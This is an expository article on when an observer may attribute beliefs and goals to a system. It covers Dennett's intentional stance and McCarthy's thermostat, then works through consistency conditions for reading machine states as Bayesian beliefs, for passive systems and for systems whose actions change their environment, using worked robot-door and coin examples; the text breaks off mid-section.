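# How to attribute beliefs and goals to agents that act on their hidden environment

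## What does it mean to say that a system believes or wants something?

People often explain behaviour by saying what someone believes and wants. They explain the behaviour of animals, companies and machines in the same way, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s over when such explanations are more than a figure of speech. The argument is partly mathematical, because anyone who attributes a belief to a system is committed to claims about how that belief should change with new information, and an observer can check those claims against what the system does. The check is hardest when the system cannot fully observe its surroundings and changes them by acting.

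A robot has stopped in front of a door. Its camera sometimes returns "open" when the door is shut or "closed" when it is open. The camera returns "closed", the arm pushes, the camera returns "open", and the robot drives on. While the arm is pushing, a bystander remarks that the robot thinks the door is shut and wants to get through. This description lets the bystander predict that the robot will push again if the door does not move, without knowing anything about its motors or code.

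It is harder to justify the claim that the robot believes the door is shut. An engineer who opened the robot would find numbers in a memory chip, none of them labelled "the door is shut". Until the robot pushes the door, its movements are also consistent with believing that the door is open and wanting to exercise its arm. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe this problem as circular, because one cannot infer preferences from choices without knowing the beliefs, or beliefs from behaviour without knowing something about the preferences.

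### Dennett's stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. For the robot, that means currents, torques and the friction of a hinge. Someone who takes the design stance skips those details and assumes that the thing will do what its designer built it to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett's rule is to assume that the system believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. Attributing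 a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a bad camera reading.

Dennett concluded from this that anything is a believer if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to being one. This definition might seem to include too much, and Dennett tested it on a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett disqualified it because the intentional stance adds no predictive power here. Everybody already knew that the lectern would not move, and the speaker tailored the beliefs and desires to fit.

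Robert Nozick asked whether Martians who knew enough physics to predict Wall Street particle by particle would have any more reason to see people as believers than a clever engineer has to see thermostats that way. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of finger and vocal cord, and the market responds the same way to any of them. Only an observer who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires sees what those movements have in common. So observers are free to choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it then works is an objective fact. Dennett allowed that two rival attributions may sometimes work about equally well, and held that there may then be no further fact about which is right.

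### The thermostat dispute and "as-if" agency

Much of the later argument has been about a simpler machine, the thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", considered a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed three beliefs to it (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and defended ascribing them partly as a provocation. One modest advantage of doing so is that the same three beliefs fit all such thermostats, even though they measure temperature by many different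 mechanisms.

The philosopher John Searle found it comic that McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a thermostat. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and cites the reply as an example of "exaggerated claims on behalf of the digital computer". The technical literature is also divided. McGregor and colleagues report that Russell and Norvig, and Wooldridge and Jennings, count even simple feedback systems as agents, while Dretske and Jonas hold that a thermostat at most behaves as if it were one. People now disagree in much the same way about large language models.

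Dennett himself raises what seems to be the best objection to the claim that a thermostat literally has beliefs about temperature. The same control mechanism, attached to a different sensor and switch, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it makes its states about temperature. As the device gains more ways to get information about the room and act on it, fewer such substitutions work, until it is hard to imagine another setting in which it would function. Dennett found no point in this progression at which a mere control device becomes a believer.

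The "as-if" approach, which Simon McGregor put forward in two papers in 2016 and 2017, sets the dispute aside. The later paper defines a system as an as-if agent, relative to a formal theory of rationality R and some cognitive parameters C, if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that would be rational under R with those parameters. For the robot, R might be the rule "maximise expected reward given your beliefs", and C the particular beliefs and rewards. The question is then whether we can consistently treat the system as an agent, which leaves open whether a "true" agent needs something more. McGregor and colleagues argue that even if the sceptics are right about thermostats, it is worth having a theory of the sense in which a thermostat acts like an agent. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), adds that taking the stance is optional and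 that a system will in general allow many different interpretations. The as-if approach doesn't settle Searle's worry about whether the robot really believes anything.

### Consistent, true, useful

One reason to doubt that the robot thinks the door is shut is that the beliefs attributed to it may not be coherent over time. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (a POMDP is a kind of decision problem with hidden states), test for this coherence instead of comparing predictions as Dennett does. They assume that the observer knows how the system works physically, and ask whether the observer can assign meanings to its internal states so that they appear to carry out belief updating and decision making. If the state before a camera reading stands for one belief, the state after it must stand for that belief correctly updated on the reading. They call the assignment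 of beliefs to internal states an interpretation map.

A consistent belief can still be false. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, point out that a system may reason correctly in one environment and then end up in another where the same inferences fail. Suppose the robot's arm has lost its motor. The program still treats every push as likely to open the door, so the belief an observer would attribute to the robot moves towards "open" while the door stays shut. Each step follows correctly from the model that the observer attributes to the robot, but that model is wrong. McCarthy likewise held that a good ascription matches our ideas of what the machine would believe, and that those beliefs need not be true.

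Consistency also doesn't make an attribution useful. The lectern's belief never changes, so it is perfectly consistent, but attributing it is trivial and explains nothing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two stances by how simply each accounts for what a thing does. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabolic path, whereas Newton's laws do. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, chooses moves without looking ahead, but "it wants to win at go" is still a shorter description than a mechanical one, which would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

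Attributions of beliefs and wants are also often useful without being consistent. Biehl and Virgo require exact updating by the rules of probability. People do not manage this, yet they successfully predict one another by talking about beliefs and wants. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies consistent attributions but does not rank them by how natural or helpful they are, which is what mattered most to Dennett.

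### Filtering, machines and policies

The door example can also introduce the mathematics. The numbers come from the textbook *Probabilistic robotics* (Thrun, Burgard and Fox, 2005). *Class Meeting 03*, a page from a University of Chicago robotics course, sets the same case as an exercise.

The hidden state h is the part of the environment that the system cannot read directly, in this case whether the door is open or closed. A sensor value s is the input at one time step, such as the camera's "open". An action a is an output, such as a push. A conditional probability P(x | y) is the probability of x given y. If the door is open, the camera returns "open" with probability 0.6 and "closed" with probability 0.4. If the door is closed, it returns "closed" with probability 0.8 and "open" with 0.2. A belief is a probability distribution over hidden states, and the robot starts with 0.5 for each.

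Bayes' rule turns the camera's error rates into a new belief:

P(h | s) = P(s | h) · P(h) / P(s)

Suppose the agent's first reading is "closed". Multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability of that reading gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for a closed door and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for an open one. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives a probability of two thirds that the door is closed. Saying that the agent "thinks the door is shut" at this point means that it assigns odds of two to one to the door being closed.

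Between one look and the next, the door may change. Bayesian filtering deals with this by first predicting the change and then correcting the prediction with the new sensor value. Write b(h) for the present belief and h′ for the next hidden state:

predict: b̄(h′) = Σₕ P(h′ | h, a) · b(h)

correct: b′(h′) = η · P(s | h′) · b̄(h′)

The factor η only makes the new probabilities sum to one. In the textbook's example, a push opens a closed door with probability 0.8, an open door stays open, and nothing else moves the door. If the robot starts again from even odds, does nothing and reads "open", its belief that the door is open becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The robot then pushes, and the prediction becomes 1 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. A second "open" reading gives 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 for open and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 for closed, so the belief ends at about 0.983. Most of the rise from 0.75 came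 from the push, before the camera's second reading.

The probabilities for the door and the camera together form a model, written κ, which gives the probabilities of the next hidden state and sensor value for each hidden state and action. Given a model, we can calculate whether attributed beliefs are consistent. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.75 to the door being open, does nothing, and the camera returns "closed". Its new belief should then be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. Attributing a belief of 0.9 at that point would be inconsistent under this model, even if the door were open and 0.9 were therefore closer to the truth.

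We also need to describe the system that is supposed to have the belief. A Moore machine is a system whose output depends only on its internal state m, which each input updates. We can model McCarthy's thermostat as a Moore machine with four states: too cold with the heat on, OK with the heat on, OK with the heat off, and too hot with the heat off. An OK reading leaves the heat as it was. The thermostat believes the room is OK in both middle states, but its outputs differ, so McCarthy's three beliefs alone do not determine what the furnace will do.

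To describe wants, Biehl and Virgo use the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with hidden states, actions, sensor values, a model of how they depend on one another, and a reward for each outcome. In the door example, getting through might earn a reward of 1 and driving into a shut door a reward of −100. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each belief or history. One such policy is to push until the belief that the door is open passes 0.99, then drive. Because the penalty for hitting a shut door is so large, driving at a belief of 0.983 has an expected reward of 0.983 × 1 − 0.017 × 100, or about −0.7. After one more push, the expected reward of driving is positive.

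An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less. POMDPs suit the purpose because one can write such policies as functions of the belief. "It wants to get through" can now mean that the robot's actions are optimal, given the beliefs attributed to it, for a reward that it earns by getting through. The hidden state and the reward are both part of the interpretation, so neither has to exist in the physical world.

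### What the observer has to go on

An observer may know how a system works inside, or only its inputs and outputs. McCarthy distinguished structural definitions of belief, which refer to the state of the machine, from behavioural ones, which refer to what it does or would do. Virgo and colleagues, and Biehl and Virgo, start from the system's internal state and assume that the rule by which it changes is known. Biehl and Virgo call this a strong assumption. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour, but they assume the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs over any number of trials. They represent this knowledge as a transducer. Orseau and colleagues use only a single recorded run.

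Even someone who has a system's program still needs to attribute beliefs and goals to it. McCarthy noted that the program's state at a given moment usually cannot be observed directly, and that a simulation may run a billion times too slowly. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure is known, but most useful for machines whose structure is largely unknown.

Evidence from behavior and evidence from internal states can also support different attributions. Suppose one robot keeps a log of every camera reading and another keeps only the latest, and both push when the latest reading is "closed" and drive when it is "open". An observer who sees only their behavior cannot tell them apart. An observer who also sees their internal states can attribute to the first robot a belief that grows firmer as the same reading repeats. The second robot has only two internal states,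 so the observer can attribute at most two beliefs to it.

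## When can the state of a system that only observes be read as a belief?

Suppose someone unplugs the robot's arm and wheels but leaves the camera running. The robot now only watches the door, and its memory changes with each reading. Virgo and colleagues work out when an observer can read such a system's internal states as beliefs. This is the simplest case because nothing the system does can affect what it sees next.

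### The machine, the map and the model

A machine here is a Moore machine without the output, and its updates may involve chance. We write μ(m′ | m, s) for the probability that a machine in state m moves to state m′ when it receives the sensor value s. In a deterministic machine, such as a program running without faults, one next state has probability 1 and the others have probability 0.

An experimenter could in principle measure μ, but no measurement of the machine would reveal the two things the observer adds. The first is the interpretation map ψ, where ψ(h | m) is the probability that the machine in state m is interpreted as assigning to the hidden state h. The second is the attributed model κ, where κ(h′, s | h) is the probability that a hidden state h changes to h′ and produces the sensor value s in the process. Virgo and colleagues call a machine together with one choice of ψ and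 κ a "reasoner".

### The consistency equation

Suppose the machine receives s and moves from m to m′. An observer can find the new belief either by looking up the belief that ψ assigns to m′, or by taking the belief that ψ assigns to m and using κ and Bayes' rule to update it on s. The interpretation is consistent if both methods always give the same belief. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, draw this condition as a square, with the machine's states along the bottom, the beliefs along the top, and two routes between opposite corners that must agree.

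To write this in symbols, first combine the present belief with the model:

ψ(h′, s | m) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h) · ψ(h | m)

This is the probability, according to the reasoner in state m, that the next sensor value is s and the next hidden state is h′. Summing it over h′ gives ψ(s | m), the reasoner's probability for s alone. When the sets of states and inputs are finite, the consistency equation requires that, whenever μ(m′ | m, s) > 0,

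ψ(h′, s | m) = ψ(s | m) · ψ(h′ | m′) for every h′

If ψ(s | m) is above zero, we can divide by it:

ψ(h′ | m′) = ψ(h′, s | m) / ψ(s | m)

The right-hand side is one step of Bayesian filtering. The machine's own probabilities appear only in the condition μ(m′ | m, s) > 0, so it matters which transitions can happen but not how often they do. The machine's next state may even be random, as long as ψ assigns the same correct belief to every state that could come next. Virgo and colleagues also prove that if each step of a deterministic machine is consistent, the belief after a sequence of readings is the one that Bayes' rule gives for the whole sequence at once.

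If the observer assumes that the robot that remembers only its latest camera reading attributes the camera's actual error rates to its camera and takes the door never to move, the equation allows only a belief that never changes. The robot has two states, O (last reading "open") and C (last reading "closed"). A second "open" reading leaves it in O, so that reading must not change the belief assigned to O. With those error rates, the belief must therefore be completely certain. A "closed" reading moves the robot to C but cannot change a belief that is certain, so C must be assigned the same belief as O.

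The same robot has a consistent interpretation under a different model. Suppose the observer attributes to it the belief that somebody resets the door before every reading, leaving it open or closed with equal probability. The correct belief about the door then depends only on the latest reading. The probability that the door is open is 3/4 in state O and 1/3 in state C, so the attributed belief changes as the readings do.

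### A machine that counts

One of the paper's examples is a machine that keeps two counters. Its state is a pair (i, j) of positive whole numbers, and its inputs are +1 and −1. An input of +1 raises i by one, an input of −1 raises j by one, and the machine does nothing else.

An observer can read it as learning the bias of a coin. The hidden state h is a number between 0 and 1, the chance that a toss gives +1, and it never changes. The interpretation map assigns to each state a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over such chances:

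ψ(h | i, j) = hⁱ⁻¹ · (1 − h)ʲ⁻¹ / B(i, j)

Because h can take any value in a continuous range, this is a probability density, and integrals replace the sums in the consistency equation. The number B(i, j) makes the total probability one. In state (1, 1) the density is flat, so every bias is equally likely. The inputs +1, +1, −1, +1 take the machine to state (4, 2), where the density is 20h³(1 − h) and the average of h is 4/6, or two thirds.

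This is consistent because adding one to a counter has the same effect as applying Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the old density by the probability of the new input, which for +1 is h. That turns hⁱ⁻¹ into hⁱ, and rescaling the result gives the density for state (i + 1, j). The counters also record how firm the belief is. In state (40, 20) the average is still two thirds, but the standard deviation has fallen from about 0.18 to 0.06.

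Statisticians know this arrangement as a conjugate prior. A family of distributions is conjugate to a model if updating any member of the family on any data gives another member. A program can then store and update a few parameters instead of calculating with the whole distribution. For a deterministic machine and an unchanging hidden state, the consistency equation is the one Bart Jacobs had already used to define conjugate priors. Every textbook example of a conjugate prior therefore gives an example of a machine with a consistent interpretation. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) describe the 2021 work as reversing the usual procedure. A statistician starts with a model and looks for a convenient update rule, whereas here the observer starts with the update rule and looks for a model that would make sense of it.

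The hidden state can also change over time. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) treats the Kalman filter, a standard tool of control engineering, as a machine of this kind. Its beliefs are normal distributions, and in the simplest case it stores a mean and a variance. Suppose it is tracking the temperature of a room and holds a mean of 20 degrees with a variance of 3. If the temperature drifts with a variance of 1 per step, the variance before the next reading is 4. If the thermometer's error also has a variance of 4, the filter gives the prediction and the reading equal weight, so a reading of 22 moves the mean to 21 and cuts the variance to 2. Kalman derived the filter to minimise error, but the same arithmetic can be interpreted as updating beliefs.

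### A machine that keeps only the difference

Another of the paper's machines has a single counter, n, that starts at zero. The machine adds each input to n, so n stores how many more +1s than −1s it has received, but not how many of each.

An observer can read this machine as deciding between two coins, one that gives +1 with probability 0.7 and one that gives it with probability 0.3. Suppose the two are equally likely at n = 0. Each +1 multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each −1 divides them by the same amount. The odds in state n are then (7/3)ⁿ, which gives

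ψ(0.7 coin | n) = 1 / (1 + (3/7)ⁿ)

After +1, +1, −1, +1 the counter stands at 2. The odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to one, and the belief in the 0.7 coin is about 0.845. Working from the whole sequence gives the same ratio: the 0.7 coin produces it with probability 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.1029, and the 0.3 coin with probability 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.0189. Virgo and colleagues use biases of 0.75 and 0.25, for which n = 2 means odds of nine to one. (Their printed formula contains a slip: at n = 0 its two probabilities add up to a half.)

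This works only because the two biases mirror each other. Suppose the observer tried 0.7 and 0.4 instead. A +1 would multiply the odds by 7/4 and a −1 would halve them, so a +1 followed by a −1 would leave the odds at 7/8 of their original value. But the counter would be back in its original state, and ψ can assign only one belief to that state. The observer also cannot read the machine as learning an unknown bias from scratch. The counter n is 0 both before any input and after fifty of each, but a Beta belief that starts flat should have a sharp peak around one half after those hundred inputs.

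### More than one set of beliefs

At n = 2, the difference machine's state can consistently be read as a probability of either 0.845 or 0.9 for the favoured coin, each with its own κ. It can also be read as the belief of a reasoner that started out favouring one of the coins, since any starting odds are consistent.

The counting machine allows even more interpretations. Subtracting j from i gives the difference machine's n, and Virgo and colleagues show that the counting machine therefore inherits the difference machine's interpretation. In state (4, 2), an observer may say that the counting machine has a Beta belief with a mean of two thirds, or that it gives probability 0.845 to the 0.7 coin. The first belief puts the chance of another +1 on the next toss at 0.667 and the second at about 0.638, but nothing in the counters favours either interpretation.

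Virgo and colleagues leave open whether some wider context, such as what the device's designer intended or what evolution selected for, could settle which interpretation is correct. In the good-regulator paper, they take the firmer position that the observer chooses the interpretation, and that the question of which one is correct, if it makes sense at all, is about something outside the system. The failed attempt with biases of 0.7 and 0.4 shows that this choice is limited. The observer can choose only among consistent interpretations, and the machine's dynamics determine which ones are consistent.

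### Inputs the reasoner has ruled out

An input s is subjectively impossible in state m if ψ(s | m) = 0, meaning the reasoner is certain that s will not come next. If s comes anyway, both sides of the consistency equation are zero whatever belief ψ assigns to the next state, so the equation does not constrain that belief. Virgo explains this with Bayes' rule, which would require dividing by zero here and so gives no posterior for the new belief to match. The 2021 paper compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

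The paper illustrates this with a three-state machine, which we can describe using the door. In the attributed model, the door never moves and the camera never errs. The machine starts in a state that stands for even odds. An "open" or "closed" reading takes it to a state that stands for certainty that the door is in that position, and further readings of the same kind leave it there. If the machine is in the state for certainty that the door is open and then receives a "closed" reading, its next state is random. The interpretation is still consistent, because the machine behaves erratically only after inputs that the reasoner had ruled out.

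This permissiveness lets an interpretation satisfy the equation even if its beliefs change only when the equation doesn't apply. Suppose we attribute the same unmoving door and infallible camera to the robot that remembers only its latest reading. We interpret state O as certainty that the door is open and state C as certainty that it is closed. An "open" reading in O or a "closed" reading in C leaves the belief unchanged, as the equation requires. A "closed" reading in O or an "open" reading in C changes the belief, but these readings are subjectively impossible, so the equation doesn't constrain the change.

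Virgo and colleagues call their rule the minimal assumption and mention several stricter ones. An observer might leave ψ undefined for some states, require beliefs to make sense even after an impossible input, or accept only models in which no input is ever impossible. The interpretations of the counting and difference machines meet the last condition, since none of their states rules out either input.

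### Trivial interpretations and the problem of noise

Every machine has at least one consistent interpretation, because the observer can attribute to it a model with a single hidden state. The machine is then always certain of that state and never has anything to revise. A model in which the sensor values carry no information about the hidden state is hardly better. For example, one could say that McCarthy's thermostat assigns a probability of 0.3 to life on Mars and treats the room's temperature as irrelevant to the question, and no temperature reading could make this interpretation inconsistent.

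A finite machine has only trivial interpretations if any state can follow any other, whatever the input. In each state m, at least one input s must be subjectively possible, because the reasoner's probabilities for the next input add up to one. The consistency equation for m and s must hold for every state m′ that can follow, which here is every state. Since m′ appears in the equation only in the term ψ(h′ | m′), ψ must assign the same belief to every state. A finite machine can therefore have a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions have a probability of exactly zero.

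This condition is demanding for physical hardware. If a stray particle has even a remote chance of flipping any combination of bits in a memory chip, then any state of the chip can follow any other, and only trivial interpretations are possible. An observer who wants to attribute beliefs to a computer must therefore describe an idealised version that leaves out such accidents. The difficulty comes from requiring exact updating. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate updating, the kind that the free energy principle in neuroscience deals with, but they do not provide them.

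### Consistent and wrong

The consistency equation contains μ, ψ and κ but not the real environment, which is why a consistent belief can be false.

Suppose the counting machine receives a strict alternation of +1 and −1. After a hundred inputs it is in state (51, 51), and under the Beta interpretation it is confident that the coin is close to fair. It gives the next input even odds, although anyone who had watched the sequence could predict it. The attributed model treats each input as a separate toss of the same coin, and two counters cannot store the order of the inputs, so under this interpretation the reasoner cannot detect the pattern.

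The difference machine can go wrong more dramatically if it observes a fair coin but is still read as choosing between biases of 0.7 and 0.3. Both hypotheses are false and equally far from the truth, but the counter n still wanders. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 96% chance that n is at least six away from zero, and the reasoner then gives a probability of more than 0.99 to one of the two coins. A value of 100 would be unremarkable after so many tosses, and it corresponds to odds of more than 10³⁶ to one. Chance alone decides which coin the reasoner favours. Every update is correct under the attributed model, but that model does not include a fair coin.

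### A reasoner does nothing

Biehl and Virgo point out that a reasoner of this kind is not yet an agent, because it has no goal and takes no actions that could achieve one. The model κ(h′, s | h) does not include actions. When the robot's arm was working, a push alone raised the belief that the door was open. A model of this form could produce that rise only if the door tended to open by itself under the model. Its predictions would be the same whether the robot pushed or waited, so the extension to actions makes κ depend on the action as well.

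Without actions, the choice between rival interpretations of a machine also makes no practical difference. Suppose we offer the counting machine, in state (4, 2), a ticket that costs 0.65 and pays 1 if the next input is +1. The machine can't buy or refuse the ticket. A reasoner that wanted money would buy it if it held the Beta belief, which puts the chance of +1 at 0.667, and refuse it if it held the two-coin belief, which puts the chance at 0.638.

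## What changes when the system's actions alter the hidden state?

Once someone plugs the robot's arm back in, the same sensor reading can call for different beliefs, depending on what the robot has just done. A robot that has just pushed the door has more reason to think it is open than one that has just waited. In 2021, Virgo and colleagues named extending their theory to machines that influence the outside world as a next step, and Biehl and Virgo did this a year later.

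### The influenced filtering interpretation

Biehl and Virgo keep the same machine, with internal states m and transition probabilities μ(m′ | m, s). The observer still chooses a set of hidden states and an interpretation map ψ(h | m), but also chooses a set of actions and a function α that assigns to each internal state m the action α(m) it stands for. The attributed model becomes κ(h′, s | h, a), the probability that a hidden state h changes to h′ and produces the sensor value s if the action is a.

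Within a time step the action comes first. The state m fixes the action α(m), the hidden state changes, a sensor value arrives, and only then does the machine move to m′. To check an update, the observer therefore needs the action of the old state:

ψ(h′, s | m) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h, α(m)) · ψ(h | m)

As before, summing over h′ gives ψ(s | m), and the interpretation is consistent if, whenever μ(m′ | m, s) > 0,

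ψ(h′, s | m) = ψ(s | m) · ψ(h′ | m′) for every h′

Biehl and Virgo call this a consistent Bayesian influenced filtering interpretation. The second equation looks exactly like the passive one, and the only change is the α(m) inside κ. If ψ(s | m) is above zero, we can again divide by it:

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h, α(m)) · ψ(h | m) / ψ(s | m)

Engineers had long used this update to build agents. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, split an agent into a policy and a "state estimator", which computes the new belief from the old belief, the last action and the current observation. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proposes the same form of update for language models. It defines the correct belief for a history of paired actions and observations, and derives from four axioms that Bayesian filtering on those pairs is the only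 admissible update.

If there is only one action, we can drop a from κ, which leaves the passive consistency equation. We can also drop it if the attributed model gives the same probabilities for every action. Every passive interpretation is therefore also an influenced one, in which the actions make no difference.

The limits of the passive theory also carry over. A finite machine in which any state can follow any other, whatever the input, still gets the same belief in every state. Inputs can still be subjectively impossible, but whether an input is impossible now depends on the action. For example, if the robot's bump sensor can go off only while the robot is driving under the attributed model, a bump is subjectively impossible in a state that stands for waiting.

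### The same draft after a push and after a wait

Suppose the robot has a draft sensor instead of a camera. As before, a push opens a shut door with probability 0.8, and nothing else moves the door. The sensor then detects a draft with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is shut. The robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to the door being open.

If the robot pushes, the probability that the door is open rises to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 before any reading arrives. If it then feels a draft, the weights are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for open and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for shut, so its new belief that the door is open is 0.81/0.83, or about 0.976. If the robot waits and feels a draft, the weights are 0.45 for open and 0.1 for shut, so the new belief is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818. Without a draft, the belief is about 0.529 after a push and 0.111 after a wait.

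Suppose a robot alternates between pushing and waiting. Its memory holds a number b and a mark that determines whether it pushes or waits next. After each reading, it applies the update above to b and flips the mark. We interpret b as its belief that the door is open and the mark as its action. The states (0.5, push) and (0.5, wait) then have the same belief but different actions. If the robot senses a draft, its belief must go to 0.976 from the first state and to 0.818 from the second, so the two must lead to different next states.

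No action-free model on the hidden states "open" and "shut" can reproduce these beliefs. In the passive equation, the new belief depends on the machine's old state only through the old belief. Two machine states with the same belief must therefore still have the same belief after the same reading, as long as that reading is subjectively possible. At least one of the readings "draft" and "no draft" must be possible, since their probabilities add up to one, but this machine has two states that start with the same belief and end with different beliefs after either reading.

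The gap between the two beliefs can be much larger. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four cells, with a goal in the third. The other three look alike, and the agent is equally likely to be in any of them. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the other way, unless a wall blocks it. If the agent tries to go east and does not see the goal, its belief that it is in the westernmost cell falls from a third to 0.1. If it instead tries to go west and does not see the goal, the same formula raises that belief to 0.9.

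The difficulty also arises when each belief goes with exactly one action, unlike in the alternating robot, where the same belief can go with two. In another of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples, there is a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening leaves the tiger where it is and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening either door resets the problem by placing the tiger behind a random door, and the sound that comes with the reset is equally likely to indicate either side. Their controller listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then opens the opposite door.

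A machine with five states can do this. It stores the number of "left" sounds minus the number of "right" sounds, from −2 to 2, and returns to zero after opening a door. While it listens, it works like the difference machine. Each "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3, so the belief is 0.85 at a count of 1 and about 0.97 at a count of 2.

With two hidden states, any action-free model updates the odds x on a given input to (px + q)/(rx + t), where p, q, r and t are fixed. The three listening states determine this formula for "left", which must multiply the odds by 17/3. Another "left" at a count of 2 would then have to raise the belief to about 0.995, but the machine returns to zero, where the belief is 0.5. For "right" at the same count, the formula gives 0.85, but the machine again has 0.5. An influenced interpretation avoids both contradictions because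 the machine is opening a door at a count of 2, so different probabilities apply.

### Putting the machine into its own hidden state

The argument above assumed that the hidden state was only the door. If the machine is deterministic, the observer can restore the passive equation by including more in the hidden state.

Write u(m, s) for the state that a deterministic machine enters from m on input s. Let the new hidden state be a pair (h, n), where h is the old hidden state and n is a copy of the machine's internal state. Starting from a consistent influenced interpretation, define a new model and a new interpretation map:

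κ\*(h′, n′, s | h, n) = κ(h′, s | h, α(n)) if n′ = u(n, s), and 0 otherwise

ψ\*(h, n | m) = ψ(h | m) if n = m, and 0 otherwise

The model κ\* takes no action as an argument. The map ψ\* attributes to state m the old belief about h, together with certainty that the machine is in state m. Because of that certainty, only the terms with n = m survive in the passive sum:

ψ\*(h′, n′, s | m) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h, α(m)) · ψ(h | m) = ψ(h′, s | m) if n′ = u(m, s), and 0 otherwise

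Summing over h′ and n′ gives ψ\*(s | m) = ψ(s | m). The machine's actual next state is m′ = u(m, s), so the passive equation requires two things. For n′ = m′, it requires

ψ(h′, s | m) = ψ(s | m) · ψ(h′ | m′)

which is the influenced consistency equation, and we assumed that it holds. For any other n′, both sides are zero. The passive equation therefore holds for every state and every input.

For the alternating robot, the states (0.5, push) and (0.5, wait) no longer have the same belief. The two beliefs give the same probabilities for the door, but each assigns probability 1 to a different machine state. Under κ\*, a shut door tends to open when the machine is in a state marked "push", much as it might tend to open in windy weather.

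This construction fails for machines that update at random. Suppose the same reading can take the machine from m to either of two states. If the reading is subjectively possible, the passive equation requires both states to have the same belief, but ψ\* assigns them beliefs that put probability 1 on different machine states.

Consistency is also easier to achieve once the machine is part of the hidden state. We could leave out the door and attribute to any deterministic machine only the belief that it is in its current state, along with arbitrary fixed probabilities for its inputs. This satisfies the passive equation, and the belief changes whenever the machine's state does. But this attribution explains nothing about what the machine has learned of its surroundings.

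More seriously, κ\* loses the machine's beliefs about actions it does not take. Suppose the robot is in the state (0.5, wait), and we ask what would have followed from a push. In the influenced interpretation, we change a from "wait" to "push" and leave everything else alone, and the probability that the door is open before the reading rises from 0.5 to 0.9. κ\* has no a to change. We could look up a state marked "push" instead, but that would be a machine with a different memory, and for a robot that always waits, even that is impossible. One observer might attribute to such a robot the belief that a push would open the door, and another the belief that a push would jam it. If their models agree about waiting, both produce the same κ\*.

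*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of world model. An environment model predicts observations for any sequence of actions it is given. A joint model takes no inputs and predicts the actions and observations that a particular agent and environment produce together. If the agent's policy is deterministic, the joint model covers only one action after each history. In the restricted environment model that the paper derives from the joint one, any other action leads to a dead-end state that returns only a failure symbol.

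Their example shows how much smaller a model can become without those other actions. The hidden state is a bit. One action resets it with a fair coin toss, the other holds it fixed, and both produce a noisy reading of it. If the readings are right four times out of five, for example, each reading of 1 during a run of holds multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by four. A model that covers runs of any length therefore needs infinitely many states. Baltieri and colleagues then connect the environment to a controller with three memory states, which never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it. The joint model of the two has only five states. They conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's own runs may describe the agent and its surroundings together, and may not show how the surroundings would respond to other actions.

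The influenced equation is still no better a test of beliefs about actions the system never takes, because it uses κ only at the action α(m). For the robot that always waits, any belief about pushing is consistent with the equation. The influenced interpretation can include such a belief, but an observer cannot tell from the robot's updates whether the attribution is right. This matters when the observer wants to explain why waiting was the better choice, since that requires comparing it with pushing.

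### Changing the door and looking at it

A push matters because it can move the door. Other actions leave the door alone and change only what the robot senses. To separate the two effects, we can write the model as a product, as Biehl and Virgo do in a worked example:

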